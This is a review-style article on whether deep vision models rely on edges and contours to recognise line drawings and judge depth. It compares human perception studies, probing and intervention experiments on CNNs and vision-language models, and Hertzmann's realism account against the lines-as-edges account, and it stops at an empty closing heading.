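# Whether deep vision models rely on edges and contours in line drawings and sketches

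## Line drawings, edges and the models tested on them

A line drawing shows an object in lines that closely follow its real contours, with little or no shading. People recognise objects in such drawings about as quickly as in photographs, although natural scenes contain few things that look like black lines on white paper. Deep vision models are neural networks that turn an image into a label, a sentence or a map of distances, and the older ones learned almost entirely from photographs. Researchers test them on line drawings and sketches to find out whether contours are enough for them too, or whether they need the colour and surface pattern that drawings leave out. The tests also bear on whether models treat a drawn line as people do, as the place where one thing ends and another begins. A model might name a drawing correctly without treating its lines this way.

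### One object in five pictures

A photograph of a brown goat with a white patch on its flank, standing on a sunny hillside, contains colour, gradual shading over the belly, the shadow of the head on the neck, and texture, which is the fine, repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or grass. It also contains edges, which are places in an image where brightness or colour changes sharply, whatever the cause in the scene. A contour is a connected curve of edges, or a drawn line, that bounds or divides a form.

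| Picture of the goat | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Colour, shading, texture, shadows, contours | Distance itself, which survives only through cues in the image |
| Line drawing | The outline and main inner contours, in their true places | Colour, most shading and texture, usually the shadows |
| Sketch | The main parts and their rough arrangement | Much detail, and some of the true contours and proportions |
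| Silhouette | The outer outline, filled with one uniform tone | Everything inside the outline, such as the eye or a leg that crosses another |
| Edge map | The position of each sharp change that a program detects | Colour, gradual shading, and any record of what caused the change |

Drawings and sketches differ in how far they depart from photographs. For *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) used photographs of 42 objects and had a professional artist make a drawing and a sketch of each object. The drawings differed strongly from the photographs in colour and texture but kept similar contours, while the sketches also distorted the contours and the size of some features. Despite its name, ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 pictures for each of 1,000 kinds of object, consists of what Singer and colleagues call drawings. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026)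 went further than sketches in *MindSet*, a toolbox of images from psychological experiments, by breaking line drawings into dots and short segments. People can still identify the objects in these images.

A program can compute a simple edge map by subtraction. Suppose the brightness values along one row of pixels, from the pale hillside into the goat's back, run 200, 200, 80, 80. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, −120, 0, and the program marks the spot where the difference is large. A row that crosses a black pen line on white paper might run 255, 255, 0, 255, 255, which gives differences of 0, −255, 255, 0. The drawn line therefore produces two edges of opposite sign, one on each side of the stroke, while the photographed boundary it stands for produces only one.

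### What causes an edge, and which edges people draw

An occluding contour is the curve in an image where a surface turns out of sight and hides what lies behind it, such as the outline of a goat's back against a hill. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, gives the condition for a smooth surface as **n** · (**p** − **c**) = 0, where **p** is a point on the surface, **n** is the direction the surface faces at that point, and **c** is the camera's position. The product is zero where the line of sight just grazes the surface. The next visible surface past the contour is usually farther away, so an occluding contour signals a step in depth.

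Other edges do not mark a jump in distance. At a crease, such as the ridge of a horn or the corner of a box, two surfaces meet at an angle and the distance changes without a jump. The border of the white patch is a surface marking, where the pigment changes but the body continues underneath. A shadow's border comes from the light alone. Texture produces thousands of edges, since each tuft of fur has a light side and a dark side. Over a few pixels, all of these edges can look identical, and they can be told apart only by their surroundings.

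People select among these edges when they draw. In *Where to draw the line?* (2021), Sheng, Wilder and Walther asked art students and psychology students to trace the important lines in 18 photographs of scenes such as beaches, streets and offices. They matched the lines across 371 tracings and counted how often people had drawn each one. They then made two half-drawings of each scene with about the same amount of ink, one from the lines most people had drawn and one from the lines few had drawn. Another group of students saw each half-drawing for 53 milliseconds and sorted it into one of six kinds of scene. They were right 63% of the time with the common lines and 43% with the rare ones, compared with about 17% for guessing.

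The common lines were more often occlusion boundaries, and the rare ones more often marked a change in the direction of a surface. Shadow and texture lines were about equally frequent in both halves, but this result is weaker than it looks because the comparison left out shadows that nobody traced. Also, a single researcher labelled the causes of the lines by eye.

The students in that study were asked to pick out what mattered. In *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, Schmittwilken, Haverkamp and Maertens (2025) gave 20 observers the more literal task of tracing every visible edge in 30 greyscale photographs. They defined an edge as a sudden change in brightness and told observers to ignore fine texture such as grass. Even so, few observers traced certain strong shadow borders, including one on a goat's neck. Observers did trace object boundaries of very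 low contrast, despite being told not to fill in contours by logic. The shadow finding came from inspecting image patches after the experiment, so it needs a dedicated test, but the wording of the task cannot easily explain it.

Unlike a line drawing, an edge map of the goat therefore includes the shadow on the neck and scattered marks from the fur. It may also have a gap where a brown leg stands in front of brown earth, which a person would easily fill in. Whoever makes a line drawing has already worked out what is in the scene and left out most edges unrelated to its shape. A model that recognises line drawings benefits from that work, and one that fails on edge maps may be failing because of the extra edges.

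### How the models turn pixels into an answer

Every model discussed here receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Singer and colleagues used, has 150,528 of them. The model multiplies and adds these numbers in a long series of layers. During training, a program adjusts the multipliers in small steps until the outputs for the training images are close to the desired ones.

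A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. Each filter is a grid of multipliers, and its output is high wherever the pixels beneath it match the pattern. The next layer applies new filters to those outputs. Between blocks of layers, pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so later values summarise larger parts of the image. VGG-16, the CNN in the study by Singer and colleagues, has five blocks, followed by three layers that combine the blocks' output into a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

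A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. In every layer, the network updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from all the other patches, computing the weights from the patches themselves. Information from an animal's horn and hoof can therefore be combined in the first layer, whereas a CNN can combine it only in a later layer where a filter covers both. This lets a transformer relate distant parts of an outline, though training may not lead it to do so.

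Vision-language models learn from images together with text. CLIP, the best-known early example, has one network for images and one for text, and training makes the numbers for a picture and its caption more similar. To classify the goat, a program compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a goat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. In chat models that accept pictures, an image network converts the picture into a form that a language model can process along with the user's question, and the language model produces an answer word by word. The answer can depend on the wording of the question and on which things often appear together in text, as well as on the image.

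A monocular depth estimation network predicts the distance of each pixel from a single image. The network may be a CNN or a transformer, and it outputs a depth map the same shape as the image, either in metres or only as relative depth. It learns from images with known or separately estimated depth and doesn't have to identify the objects in them. If the image shows a goat, one looks for a jump in predicted distance along the animal's back.

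Trained CNNs commonly have first-layer filters that respond to edges at particular angles, but this doesn't show that the networks recognise objects by their contours. The filters respond to fur and shadows as well as to an animal's outline, so a network that told goats from dogs purely by their coats would need them as much as one that used shape. The decision depends on which responses the later layers pass on, and these layers can discard information from the early ones. For example, Singer and colleagues found that in VGG-16, photographs and drawings produced similar patterns of activity in the middle layers but dissimilar ones near the output. Testing whether a decision depends on contours requires changing the contours and seeing whether the decision changes.

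### How well people recognise line drawings

The usual human baseline comes from Biederman and Ju (1988), who showed adults common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, as either colour photographs or simple line drawings, and timed their responses. Speed and error rates were almost the same for both. However, the choice of objects favoured the drawings. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993) point out in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* that 25 of the 29 objects were man-made, with a well-specified geometry that a few lines can capture. Fruits such as oranges and peaches have similar outlines, and Ostergaard and Davidoff (1985) found that people named fruit and vegetables faster in colour than in black and white.

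More recent studies also found similar accuracy for line drawings and photographs. When Singer and colleagues asked 480 people online to name their 42 objects, half of them natural and half man-made, mean accuracy was 97% for photographs, 96% for line drawings and 90% for sketches. Each participant saw only one type of picture, so no one could name a drawing by remembering its photograph. For whole scenes, Solberg (2004), in *What Kinds of Visual Information Are Used to Make Ultra-Rapid Category Decisions?*, found that rapid categorization was at least about as accurate with line drawings as with photographs.

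The way a drawing is made also matters. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that line width, contrast and exposure all changed how long people took to name a drawing. Lloyd-Jones and Luckhurst found that people were slower with non-living things than with living ones, and that the gap was wider for silhouettes, which lack inner lines, than for shaded line drawings. They suggest that an outline alone reveals more about an animal than about a tool. Human performance on drawings therefore depends on the objects and the style, so a fair comparison tests the model on the same pictures.

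All these participants had grown up among pictures. To test whether recognition has to be taught, Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, followed one boy who learned his words only from toys and other solid objects. Nobody named a picture in his hearing, and his parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could. At 19 months he began to seek pictures out, so the test could not be delayed any further. Hochberg and Brooks showed him 21 pictures one at a time and taped the session. In all but one case, he saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it. Two judges who had not been in the room then tried to identify each pictured object from the recording alone, given eight possible names. For the line drawings, they did far better than chance (p < 0.01).

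The study tested only one child, and he had already been exposed to some pictures, including billboards on the highway, a Japanese print on a wall at home and a decal of babies on his high chair. Still, the study makes it unlikely that children learn to understand line drawings as they learn words, by having someone pair each picture with its object. Hochberg and Brooks inferred that the boy responded to lines on paper as he had already learned to respond to the edges of surfaces. They left open how he had come to perceive space. DeLoache, Strauss and Maynard (1979) found a similar ability much earlier, in five-month-olds, who recognised the correspondence between line drawings and photographs of faces.

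The most often cited study of adults is Kennedy and Ross (1975), on outline pictures and the Songe of Papua. Schmittwilken and colleagues cite it as evidence that communities without exposure to pictorial art recognise line drawings. By contrast, *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, published in Scientific American in 1972, presented experiments in Africa as showing that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. This conflict may arise partly because researchers tested different abilities. Hochberg and Brooks noted that the one African study they knew of, Hudson (1960), dealt with where things lie in pictured space, not with what they are. A person can recognise an antelope in a drawing and still misjudge whether it stands in front of a hill. Hertzmann notes that the studies of inexperienced viewers do not appear to have included drawings of solids with flat faces, where lines inside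 the outline represent creases. How well such viewers interpret those lines remains unknown.

The ability also does not extend to every black-and-white picture. Adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Amazon with little exposure to pictures, had difficulty with two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and pure white. Preschool children generally failed to recognise them even with the original photograph in view. Shadows remain in these images, and their borders look exactly like the borders of objects.

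## What it means for a model to use an edge as evidence

Saying that a model "uses edges" may mean only that some of its filters respond to them, or it may mean that an edge changes the model's output in the way an object's boundary should. Five claims fall within this range, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Show the same image with and without an edge and record the activity inside the network | The activity changes |
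| Encoding | Fit a linear probe to the activity of the frozen network | The probe finds the shape or depth order in new images |
| Preference | Show a cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one class and the texture of another | The answer matches the shape more often than the texture |
| Reliance | Remove or scramble the contours and leave other cues alone as far as possible | Accuracy falls |
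| Evidential use | Change only the edge, so that it signals something different about the scene | The output moves in the direction that the edge signals |

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of a network's internal activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust these weights without changing the network.

### How one claim can hold while the next fails

A network can respond to edges without encoding shape. Suppose its filters respond to horizontal and vertical strokes, and the next layer keeps only each filter's total response across the image. A square with small gaps at its corners gives the same totals as its four sides scattered over the page, so no probe of those totals could tell the two drawings apart.

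Even a successful readout may depend on something other than the property it seems to measure. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made images of black lines on grey, each with a main contour, either closed or open, among shorter distractor lines. They trained BagNet-33, a CNN whose units each cover at most 33 by 33 pixels of the 256-by-256 image, to distinguish closed contours from open ones. It classified close to 90% of the images correctly without tracing any contour all the way around. A loose end on a short segment often indicated an open contour, because the distractors had only long segments.

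*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong decodability in models that control robots. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can extract a signal correlated with it on inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the parts of the input on which the property depends. Neither kind of decodability establishes whether the model uses the signal in its decisions.

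A network can encode an object's shape and still classify the object by its texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) reports that ResNet-50, a CNN, gave an image of a cat with elephant skin the top label "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) used probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to test two CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, a probe identified the shape, out of 16 possibilities, 77.9% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 66.2% of the time from ResNet-50's, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Yet when the networks' own answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched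 the shape only 37.5% of the time for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50. Probes did worse on later layers, which suggests that the layers nearest the decision discard some of the shape information.

These probes predicted only one class per image. *Shape or Texture* (2021) points out that this doesn't show how much of the shape a network encodes pixel by pixel. For example, a probe could identify a cat from just the curve of an ear.

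A network may choose texture over shape when the two conflict, perhaps because the texture is more conspicuous there, and still depend heavily on local shape in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape. People kept 76% after the shuffling. The measurement is imperfect because shuffling also adds straight borders between the pieces and smoothing leaves some texture behind.

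A model can rely on lines without using them as evidence for the property it is meant to judge. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to judge whether contours were closed, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. The images contained only lines on a uniform background, so the network had to use the lines to do better than chance. But when they changed the lines' width or colour, which has no bearing on whether a contour is closed, accuracy fell to chance or close to it. They conclude that the network probably solves the task differently from people, but add that the failures don't prove it lacks the concept of a closed contour.

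### Changing only the edge

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, came close to a direct test of evidential use. They studied MonoDepth, a CNN that had learned monocular depth estimation from street scenes, and edited a car in its input image. Removing the middle of the car had no significant effect on the depth map. With only the bottom and side edges left, the map still showed an almost complete car. Without the bottom edge, it showed two separate thin objects where the car's sides were. Any edit changes pixels and might disturb a network, but the small effect of removing the middle makes that an unlikely explanation for the split.

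The researchers also pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place until the researchers added a dark shadow under each one. Nearly all the cars in the training photographs had such a shadow. The depth map therefore became more accurate, but in response to a dark strip that usually lies beneath cars. A useful control would be to paint the same strip on an empty road. If the depth map then showed an obstacle, the strip alone would be enough to produce one. These edits covered only one network, one set of training images and a few examples.

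Other evidence suggests that depth networks use edges selectively. *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) used a second network to find the pixels that mattered for predicted depth, and found that the CNNs frequently used some edges but not all of them. The CNNs could be selecting object boundaries, or simply the strongest edges, whatever their cause.

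In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) tested twelve vision-language models on scenes with five objects of the same kind. One object differed from the rest in both size and distance, and the camera was placed so that the two differences cancelled out in the image. They then added a single depth cue, for example by moving the camera sideways until one object partly covered another. The models had to choose between "closer" and "farther". They were right 47% to 56% of the time, and none beat chance. A depth estimation network did better.

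The two commercial models were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, small models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Moving the camera also changes more than one edge. And we can't tell from a score at chance whether a model had the depth order somewhere in its activations but failed to use it.

### The latency problem

A network may capture an object's shape even when texture, colour or background outweighs it in the decision. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) call this the latency problem in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. If changing the texture changes the answer, texture affected the decision, but the network may still have usable shape information. Failure on outlines doesn't rule this out either, because a network could extract shape from the edges of real surfaces and still fail on thin lines.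 Their results allow for this possibility, since VGG-19, a CNN, had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 silhouettes but for only three of the same shapes in outline.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found latent information of this kind in recent models. They asked the models which of two objects in a computer-generated room was closer to the camera. Nearer objects usually appear lower in a picture, so the researchers built scenes in which the nearer object appeared higher. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, answered 42.8% of these questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

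They then looked for the depth order inside the model. They averaged the activations for the image patches covering object A, did the same for object B, and subtracted one average from the other to get a list of numbers **d**. The probe computes

p(A is closer) = σ(**w** · **d** + b),

where **w** holds the fitted weights, b is a fitted constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted **w** on scenes where neither size nor height in the picture predicted depth. The direction it defined gave the correct order in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading heights. As a control, they replaced real photographs with plain grey images, and accuracy on pairs with misleading heights fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. The readout therefore depended on the picture and not just on which objects the question named.

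To test whether the depth order could affect the answer, Zou and Marttinen pushed the two objects' activations further apart along the probe's direction, keeping the order the probe already gave. Accuracy on the misleading scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, while pushing in random directions gave 41.5%. The model therefore already encoded the depth order, and strengthening it enough could change the answer.

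The same method raised Gemma-4-12B's score only from 34.0% to 37.6%, and it made some models worse on real photographs. The experiment also concerned size and height in the picture. Objects never overlapped in the computer-made scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models have latent information about occluding contours.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, warns that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the patches showing the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count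 from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those patches, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

A failed probe does not prove that a model doesn't use contours. The case is much stronger when probes of several layers fail, interventions have no effect, and the model also fails on images without competing cues. Training the model further on drawings tests only whether it could learn to use contours.

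### How much a line should count

Evidence has a strength as well as a direction. Bayes' rule gives the strength for a simple case:

odds after seeing the edge = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding an edge where there is a depth step, divided by the chance of finding one where there isn't. In an example with invented numbers, one place in ten in a picture lies on a depth step, so the odds that a given place does are 1 to 9 before anyone looks for an edge.

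| | Photograph | Line drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an edge or line at a depth step | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of an edge or line elsewhere | 20% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 40 |
| Odds of a depth step, given the edge or line | 4 to 9 | 40 to 9 |
| Probability of a depth step | about 31% | about 82% |

A line in a drawing can be stronger evidence of a depth step than an edge in a photograph. Suppose 100 of 1,000 places in a scene lie on depth steps. A photograph has edges at 80 of those 100 places and at 180 of the other 900, because shadows and texture produce edges too. So 80 of its 260 edges (31%) mark a depth step. An artist leaves out most shadows and texture, so the drawing also has lines at 80 of the 100 places but at only 18 of the other 900. In the drawing, 80 of 98 lines (82%) mark a depth step.

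A model that learned the ratio of 4 from photographs and applied it to drawings would estimate the probability of a depth step at each line as 31% instead of 82%. It would still be using the line as evidence, because the line raises its estimate from 10%. But if its depth map showed a step only where the probability passed 50%, the drawing would come out flat. The error would be much smaller where there is no edge, because the probability of a depth step there is about 2.7% in the photograph and 2.2% in the drawing.

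The example understates how often lines appear where there is no depth step, because artists also draw creases and surface markings. If lines appeared at 10% of these places, the ratio would fall to 8 and the probability to 47%.

It also assumes that the model treats all edges alike, but a real network can take their surroundings into account. A drawn outline is a thin dark stroke with the same white on both sides. In photographs, strokes like that may more often be cables, cracks or writing than the boundaries of objects. If they occurred at 1% of depth steps and 2% of other places, the ratio would be 0.5, and a network that had learned it would lower its estimate from 10% to about 5% at a drawn line. A network that had learned to recognise drawings could instead give their lines more weight.

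### Two hard cases

A claim that a model uses an edge as evidence has to specify what the edge is evidence for. A classifier that labeled every white page with thin lines an envelope would be using the lines as evidence about the kind of page, not the shape drawn on it. The lines can affect its output, and they may have been good evidence of an envelope in its training photographs, but someone could rearrange the lines of a cat into a chair without changing the label. This shows only that the label ignores the shape, since a probe of the classifier's internal activations might still distinguish the cat from the chair. VGG-19 showed some of this behavior when Baker and colleagues tested it on 40 outline drawings. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of them, probably because the pages resembled training photographs of white envelopes with black writing.

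The other case is a model that recognises a drawn cat but assigns it no depth. If the model is a classifier, it has no depth output, and a correct label shows only that the lines helped to identify the animal. If it also produces a depth map, a flat map isn't clearly a mistake, since a sheet of paper is flat. A flat map also has another likely cause. According to *Reconstruction of a 3D wireframe from a single line drawing* (2026), depth models for photographs use shading, texture and familiar objects, and their assumptions don't carry over directly to sparse engineering drawings.

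A better test would use two drawings of a cat and a fence that differ only in the lines where the two cross. In one, the cat's outline is unbroken and the fence's lines stop where they meet it. In the other, the fence's lines continue and the cat's outline stops. If the model's depth order switches between the drawings, the model is using those lines as evidence of depth. If it puts the cat in front both times, it may be relying on where cats and fences usually are in photographs.

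## Two explanations of why line drawings work, and what each predicts for a network

A viewer, human or artificial, that learned to see from real scenes has no obvious reason to treat ink on paper as evidence of depth, or of anything else. Sayim and Cavanagh (2011), in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, reject any strong version of the explanation that people learn to read drawings as they learn to read letters, because infants and even chimpanzees recognise line drawings.

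The lines-as-edges hypothesis is that drawn lines trigger the same detectors in the brain as the edges of real objects. Hertzmann's realism hypothesis is that people see a drawing as a rough but realistic image of white objects under a particular light. Each gives a different reason to expect a network trained on photographs to work on drawings.

### Lines as edges

The argument of Sayim and Cavanagh has four steps:

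1. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to contours at a particular angle and not to uniform areas.
2. These neurons evolved to detect edges in natural scenes, where one side is usually lighter than the other. They respond just as well to a line, which has the same background on both sides.
3. In later areas of the visual cortex, many neurons respond to a contour whatever defines it, including a difference in colour, in texture or in which side is lighter.
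4. Lines drawn where an object has edges therefore produce much the same activity as the object itself, so the viewer sees the object.

In their example, the neurons fire along the edges of a cube but not inside its faces, and a drawing with lines in the same places triggers the same pattern. On this view, drawings work by a lucky accident that artists discovered and used.

Sayim and Cavanagh acknowledge that the argument doesn't explain how people ignore edges unrelated to an object's shape. If a drawing includes the borders of shadows, they look like the borders of objects and the picture usually becomes unreadable. One of their examples is a face that people can recognise only by interpreting its shadows. A version made only of contours doesn't show which side of each border was dark, so the face becomes a meaningless set of lines. The visual system must therefore discard shadow borders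 at some stage, but no brain study had found that stage by 2011. Neurons that respond the same way whichever side of a border is darker can't discard shadow borders alone, because their responses lack the information that identifies a shadow.

The points where lines meet also help to convey shape. When one object partly hides another, the hidden object's contour stops at the nearer object's contour and forms a T. At the front corner of a cube, three edges meet in a Y. People see each corner in a drawing of an impossible object as solid, although the whole object could not exist, which suggests that they interpret these junctions locally.

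### Drawings as scenes lit by a headlamp

In *Why Does Line Drawing Work?*, Hertzmann starts from people's ability to understand photographs. They can see the shape of an unfamiliar sculpture in a single photograph without knowing its material or lighting. If some combination of material and light made real objects look like line drawings, the same ability should work for drawings too. Hertzmann's example is an object painted white and viewed in an otherwise dark room by someone wearing a headlamp.

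The brightness of each visible point is then

I = **n** · (**c** − **p**) / |**c** − **p**|,

where **p** is again a point on the surface, **n** the direction it faces (as an arrow of length one) and **c** the viewer's position, which is now also the lamp's. The formula assumes matte paint and leaves out both light reflected between surfaces and the weakening of light with distance. Brightness is 1 where the surface faces the viewer and falls to 0 at an occluding contour, where **n** · (**p** − **c**) = 0.

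For example, take a ball of radius 1, seen from so far away that all lines of sight are parallel. At a distance r from the centre of the ball's image, the component of **n** towards the viewer is √(1 − r²), so the brightness is also √(1 − r²).

| Distance from the centre, r | Brightness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.954 | 0.3 |
| 0.995 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The region darker than 0.3 is a thin ring beyond r = 0.954 that covers 9% of the disc. If the image is 10 cm across, this ring is 2.3 mm wide, and the part darker than 0.1 is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, so someone copying the image onto white paper with a black pen would draw a circle.

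This dark ring resembles a drawn line more closely than an ordinary photographed boundary does, because its brightness changes on both sides, as a pen stroke's does. The image darkens gradually inside the rim and returns suddenly to white outside it.

More complicated objects also have dark lines inside their outlines. Where a surface turns almost edge-on to the viewer and then back again, as in a fold of cloth, brightness dips and rises, forming a valley in the brightness values. Hertzmann's model draws lines along the occluding contours, where I = 0, and along the valleys where I is above 0 but below a chosen threshold. Researchers in computer graphics call the lines along these valleys suggestive contours. The ball has none, because its brightness falls steadily from the centre to the rim.

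The arrangement also removes most of the edges that artists leave out. White paint covers surface markings, and a lamp at the viewer's eye casts shadows only on surfaces the viewer can't see. Hertzmann argues that people need not have often seen white objects by headlamp, because they are familiar with white objects, such as pale bones or mushrooms, and with light from a single source, such as the full moon, and human vision copes well with new combinations.

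### Four objections to lines as edges

Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, raises four problems with the lines-as-edges hypothesis. One, which Sayim and Cavanagh had already acknowledged, concerns shadows and texture. Tracing experiments make this problem more serious, because even people told to trace every visible edge in a photograph often omitted strong shadow borders.

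Another objection is that people see more than edges. The visual cortex also has cells sensitive to lines and to brightness, and people can easily tell a thin black outline from a solid black silhouette, although both have edges along the same boundary. This is evidence against any claim that the outline and the silhouette look the same. It is weaker evidence against the claim that both show where the object ends, and Sayim and Cavanagh need only that claim to explain recognition.

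Hertzmann also finds no reason why the visual system would build a solid shape from a few edges and ignore the rest of the image. Some visual illusions come from assumptions that help people in everyday life, but the hypothesis doesn't include one that would explain line drawings. Sayim and Cavanagh can answer that the effect is an accident and so needs no purpose, but they would still have to explain why people see a solid object even though the paper inside the outline is blank.

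His remaining objection is that people understand stippling, mosaics, Impressionist paintings and scratchy pencil sketches, whose edges do not match those of natural images. He concedes that this doesn't disprove the lines-as-edges hypothesis, which is about plain line drawings. But a theory that explained many styles would probably explain line drawings too, making lines-as-edges unnecessary.

According to a modified version, a drawing triggers the same edge detectors as *some* realistic image of the object, such as the headlamp image, but not necessarily an ordinary photograph. This avoids the problem of shadows and texture. Hertzmann accepts that this version and the realism hypothesis could both be true. But he sees little advantage in the modified version, because the drawing and the headlamp image also have similar overall brightness and gradual changes in tone, and he sees no reason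 to think that only the edges matter.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to these objections, and two related papers do not decide between the hypotheses. *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, a later review, repeats the view that drawings exploit the brain's existing visual codes. *Are realistic details important for learning with visualizations* applies Hertzmann's account to teaching materials and suggests that reconstructing a solid object from its outline may take mental effort.

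### Where artists draw lines

If drawn lines work by imitating edges, artists might be expected to put them where images have edges. For *Where Do People Draw Lines?* (2008), Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues gave 29 artists, most of them students in art classes, computer-generated images of 12 objects, including bones, tablecloths and machine parts. The artists first drew an object freehand, using lines that conveyed its shape. They then copied their drawing over a faint version of the image, so the researchers could compare each line's position with the object. The researchers excluded careless copies, leaving 170 of the 208 drawings.

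Occluding contours, including the outer outline, made up 57% of the lines. The researchers ran an edge detector on the images and adjusted it until 80% of the pixels it marked lay within a millimetre of an artist's line. At that setting, its edges covered 76% of the artists' lines. Three methods that calculate lines from an object's three-dimensional shape together covered 81%. Most lines matched both an image edge and a line calculated from shape, so for those lines the study can't show whether the artists were following brightness or shape. At most 5% matched an image edge alone, and 14% matched none of the methods.

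Away from the occluding contours, image edges were the best single predictor of where artists drew lines. Cole and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict artists' lines from 15 measurements at each pixel, then scrambled one measurement at a time to see how much the predictions worsened. The sharpness of the brightness change had the highest importance score, 72.2, and the next highest was 43.4. When they compared the line-drawing methods in the same way, the edge detector scored 53.4 and suggestive contours scored 11.3.

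This seems to favour lines-as-edges, but the design limits the conclusion. The objects were plain matte grey, so there was no surface texture to make the edge detector mark false edges. The researchers avoided lighting the objects from the viewer's position, because suggestive contours would then have coincided with the dark valleys in the image. They also acknowledge that copying over a faint image may have biased the artists' lines towards its edges. They say that artists commonly draw shadow borders, whereas Sayim and Cavanagh claim that artists never do.

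Hertzmann replies that where people draw lines is a separate question from why viewers understand them. Suppose viewers interpret every inner line as a suggestive contour, and an artist wants to show the ridge of a nose seen from the front. The ridge may have no suggestive contour, but the nose looks flat without a line. Adding one makes the nose look more pinched than it is, though this may still be closer to its true shape than a flat nose. The artist therefore draws a line where brightness changes sharply, even though viewers interpret it as shading.

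That reply makes the realism hypothesis harder to test with drawings alone, because both lines on suggestive contours and helpful lines elsewhere are consistent with it. Hertzmann's *Apparent Ridges, Edges, and Perception of Line Drawing* proposes a more direct test. It requires a program that reconstructs a shape by treating each line as an occluding or suggestive contour. He predicts that the drawing made only of those contours will often not give the most accurate reconstruction.

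A third possibility is that artists draw the features of a surface after working out its shape. Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, had seven people mark ridges and valleys on images of three smooth objects, each under two lighting arrangements. The marks correlated 0.71 with the curvature of the surface but only 0.36 with the corresponding curvature of the brightness pattern. When the brighter light moved from one side to the other, the two images of an object had a correlation of −0.43, but the marks on them had a correlation of 0.78. Norman and Todd argue that artists depict this pattern of surface curvature in line drawings. But the participants marked shaded images, so the experiment doesn't show how people infer a surface from a drawing's lines.

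### White lines, cubes and hatching

White lines on black have edges in the same places as black lines on white, but with light and dark reversed. If later neurons ignore which side is lighter, people should see much the same object in both. Hertzmann expects people to see the same shape, but under different lighting. He compares white lines to rim lighting, in which a photographer lights a subject from the sides so that its outline shines. He observes that white-on-black drawings seem to glow a little, like neon signs at night.

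This match is looser than the one between black lines and a headlamp. If a ring of distant lights surrounds the matte ball at right angles to the line of sight, the ball's brightness is proportional to r. At r = 0.8, the ball is still 80% as bright as at the rim, so the bright band is much wider than a drawn line. Moving the lights slightly behind the ball would narrow the band.

Lines-as-edges explains cubes more easily. In ordinary light, a cube's three visible faces usually differ in brightness, which creates edges where people draw lines. Under the headlamp, each face of a distant cube has one even tone, with no dark valley between faces. If the viewer looks along the diagonal through the nearest corner, all three faces have a brightness of 1/√3, or about 0.58. They merge into a plain hexagon, whereas a line drawing from the same position has three lines meeting in the middle.

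Hertzmann suggests that people see the cube's outline as very slightly rounded corners. They might see the inner lines as marks painted along the edges or as narrow grooves that little light enters, or they might learn what such lines mean. He presents these only as possibilities, and with so many of them, success or failure on cubes would be weak evidence about whether the realism hypothesis is right.

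Hatching, or shading with rows of closely spaced strokes, favours the realism hypothesis. Each stroke creates two edges where the object may have none, so lines-as-edges needs some further process to explain why a hatched ball doesn't look striped. Hertzmann proposes that the strokes approximate the grey tones of a realistic image. An artist can add hatching to a bare outline until it approaches a photograph, with no clear point at which one kind of picture becomes the other. Viewers still have to tell strokes that represent shade from strokes that represent surface markings, but Hertzmann argues that people already separate shading from texture in natural scenes.

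### Predictions for a network trained only on photographs

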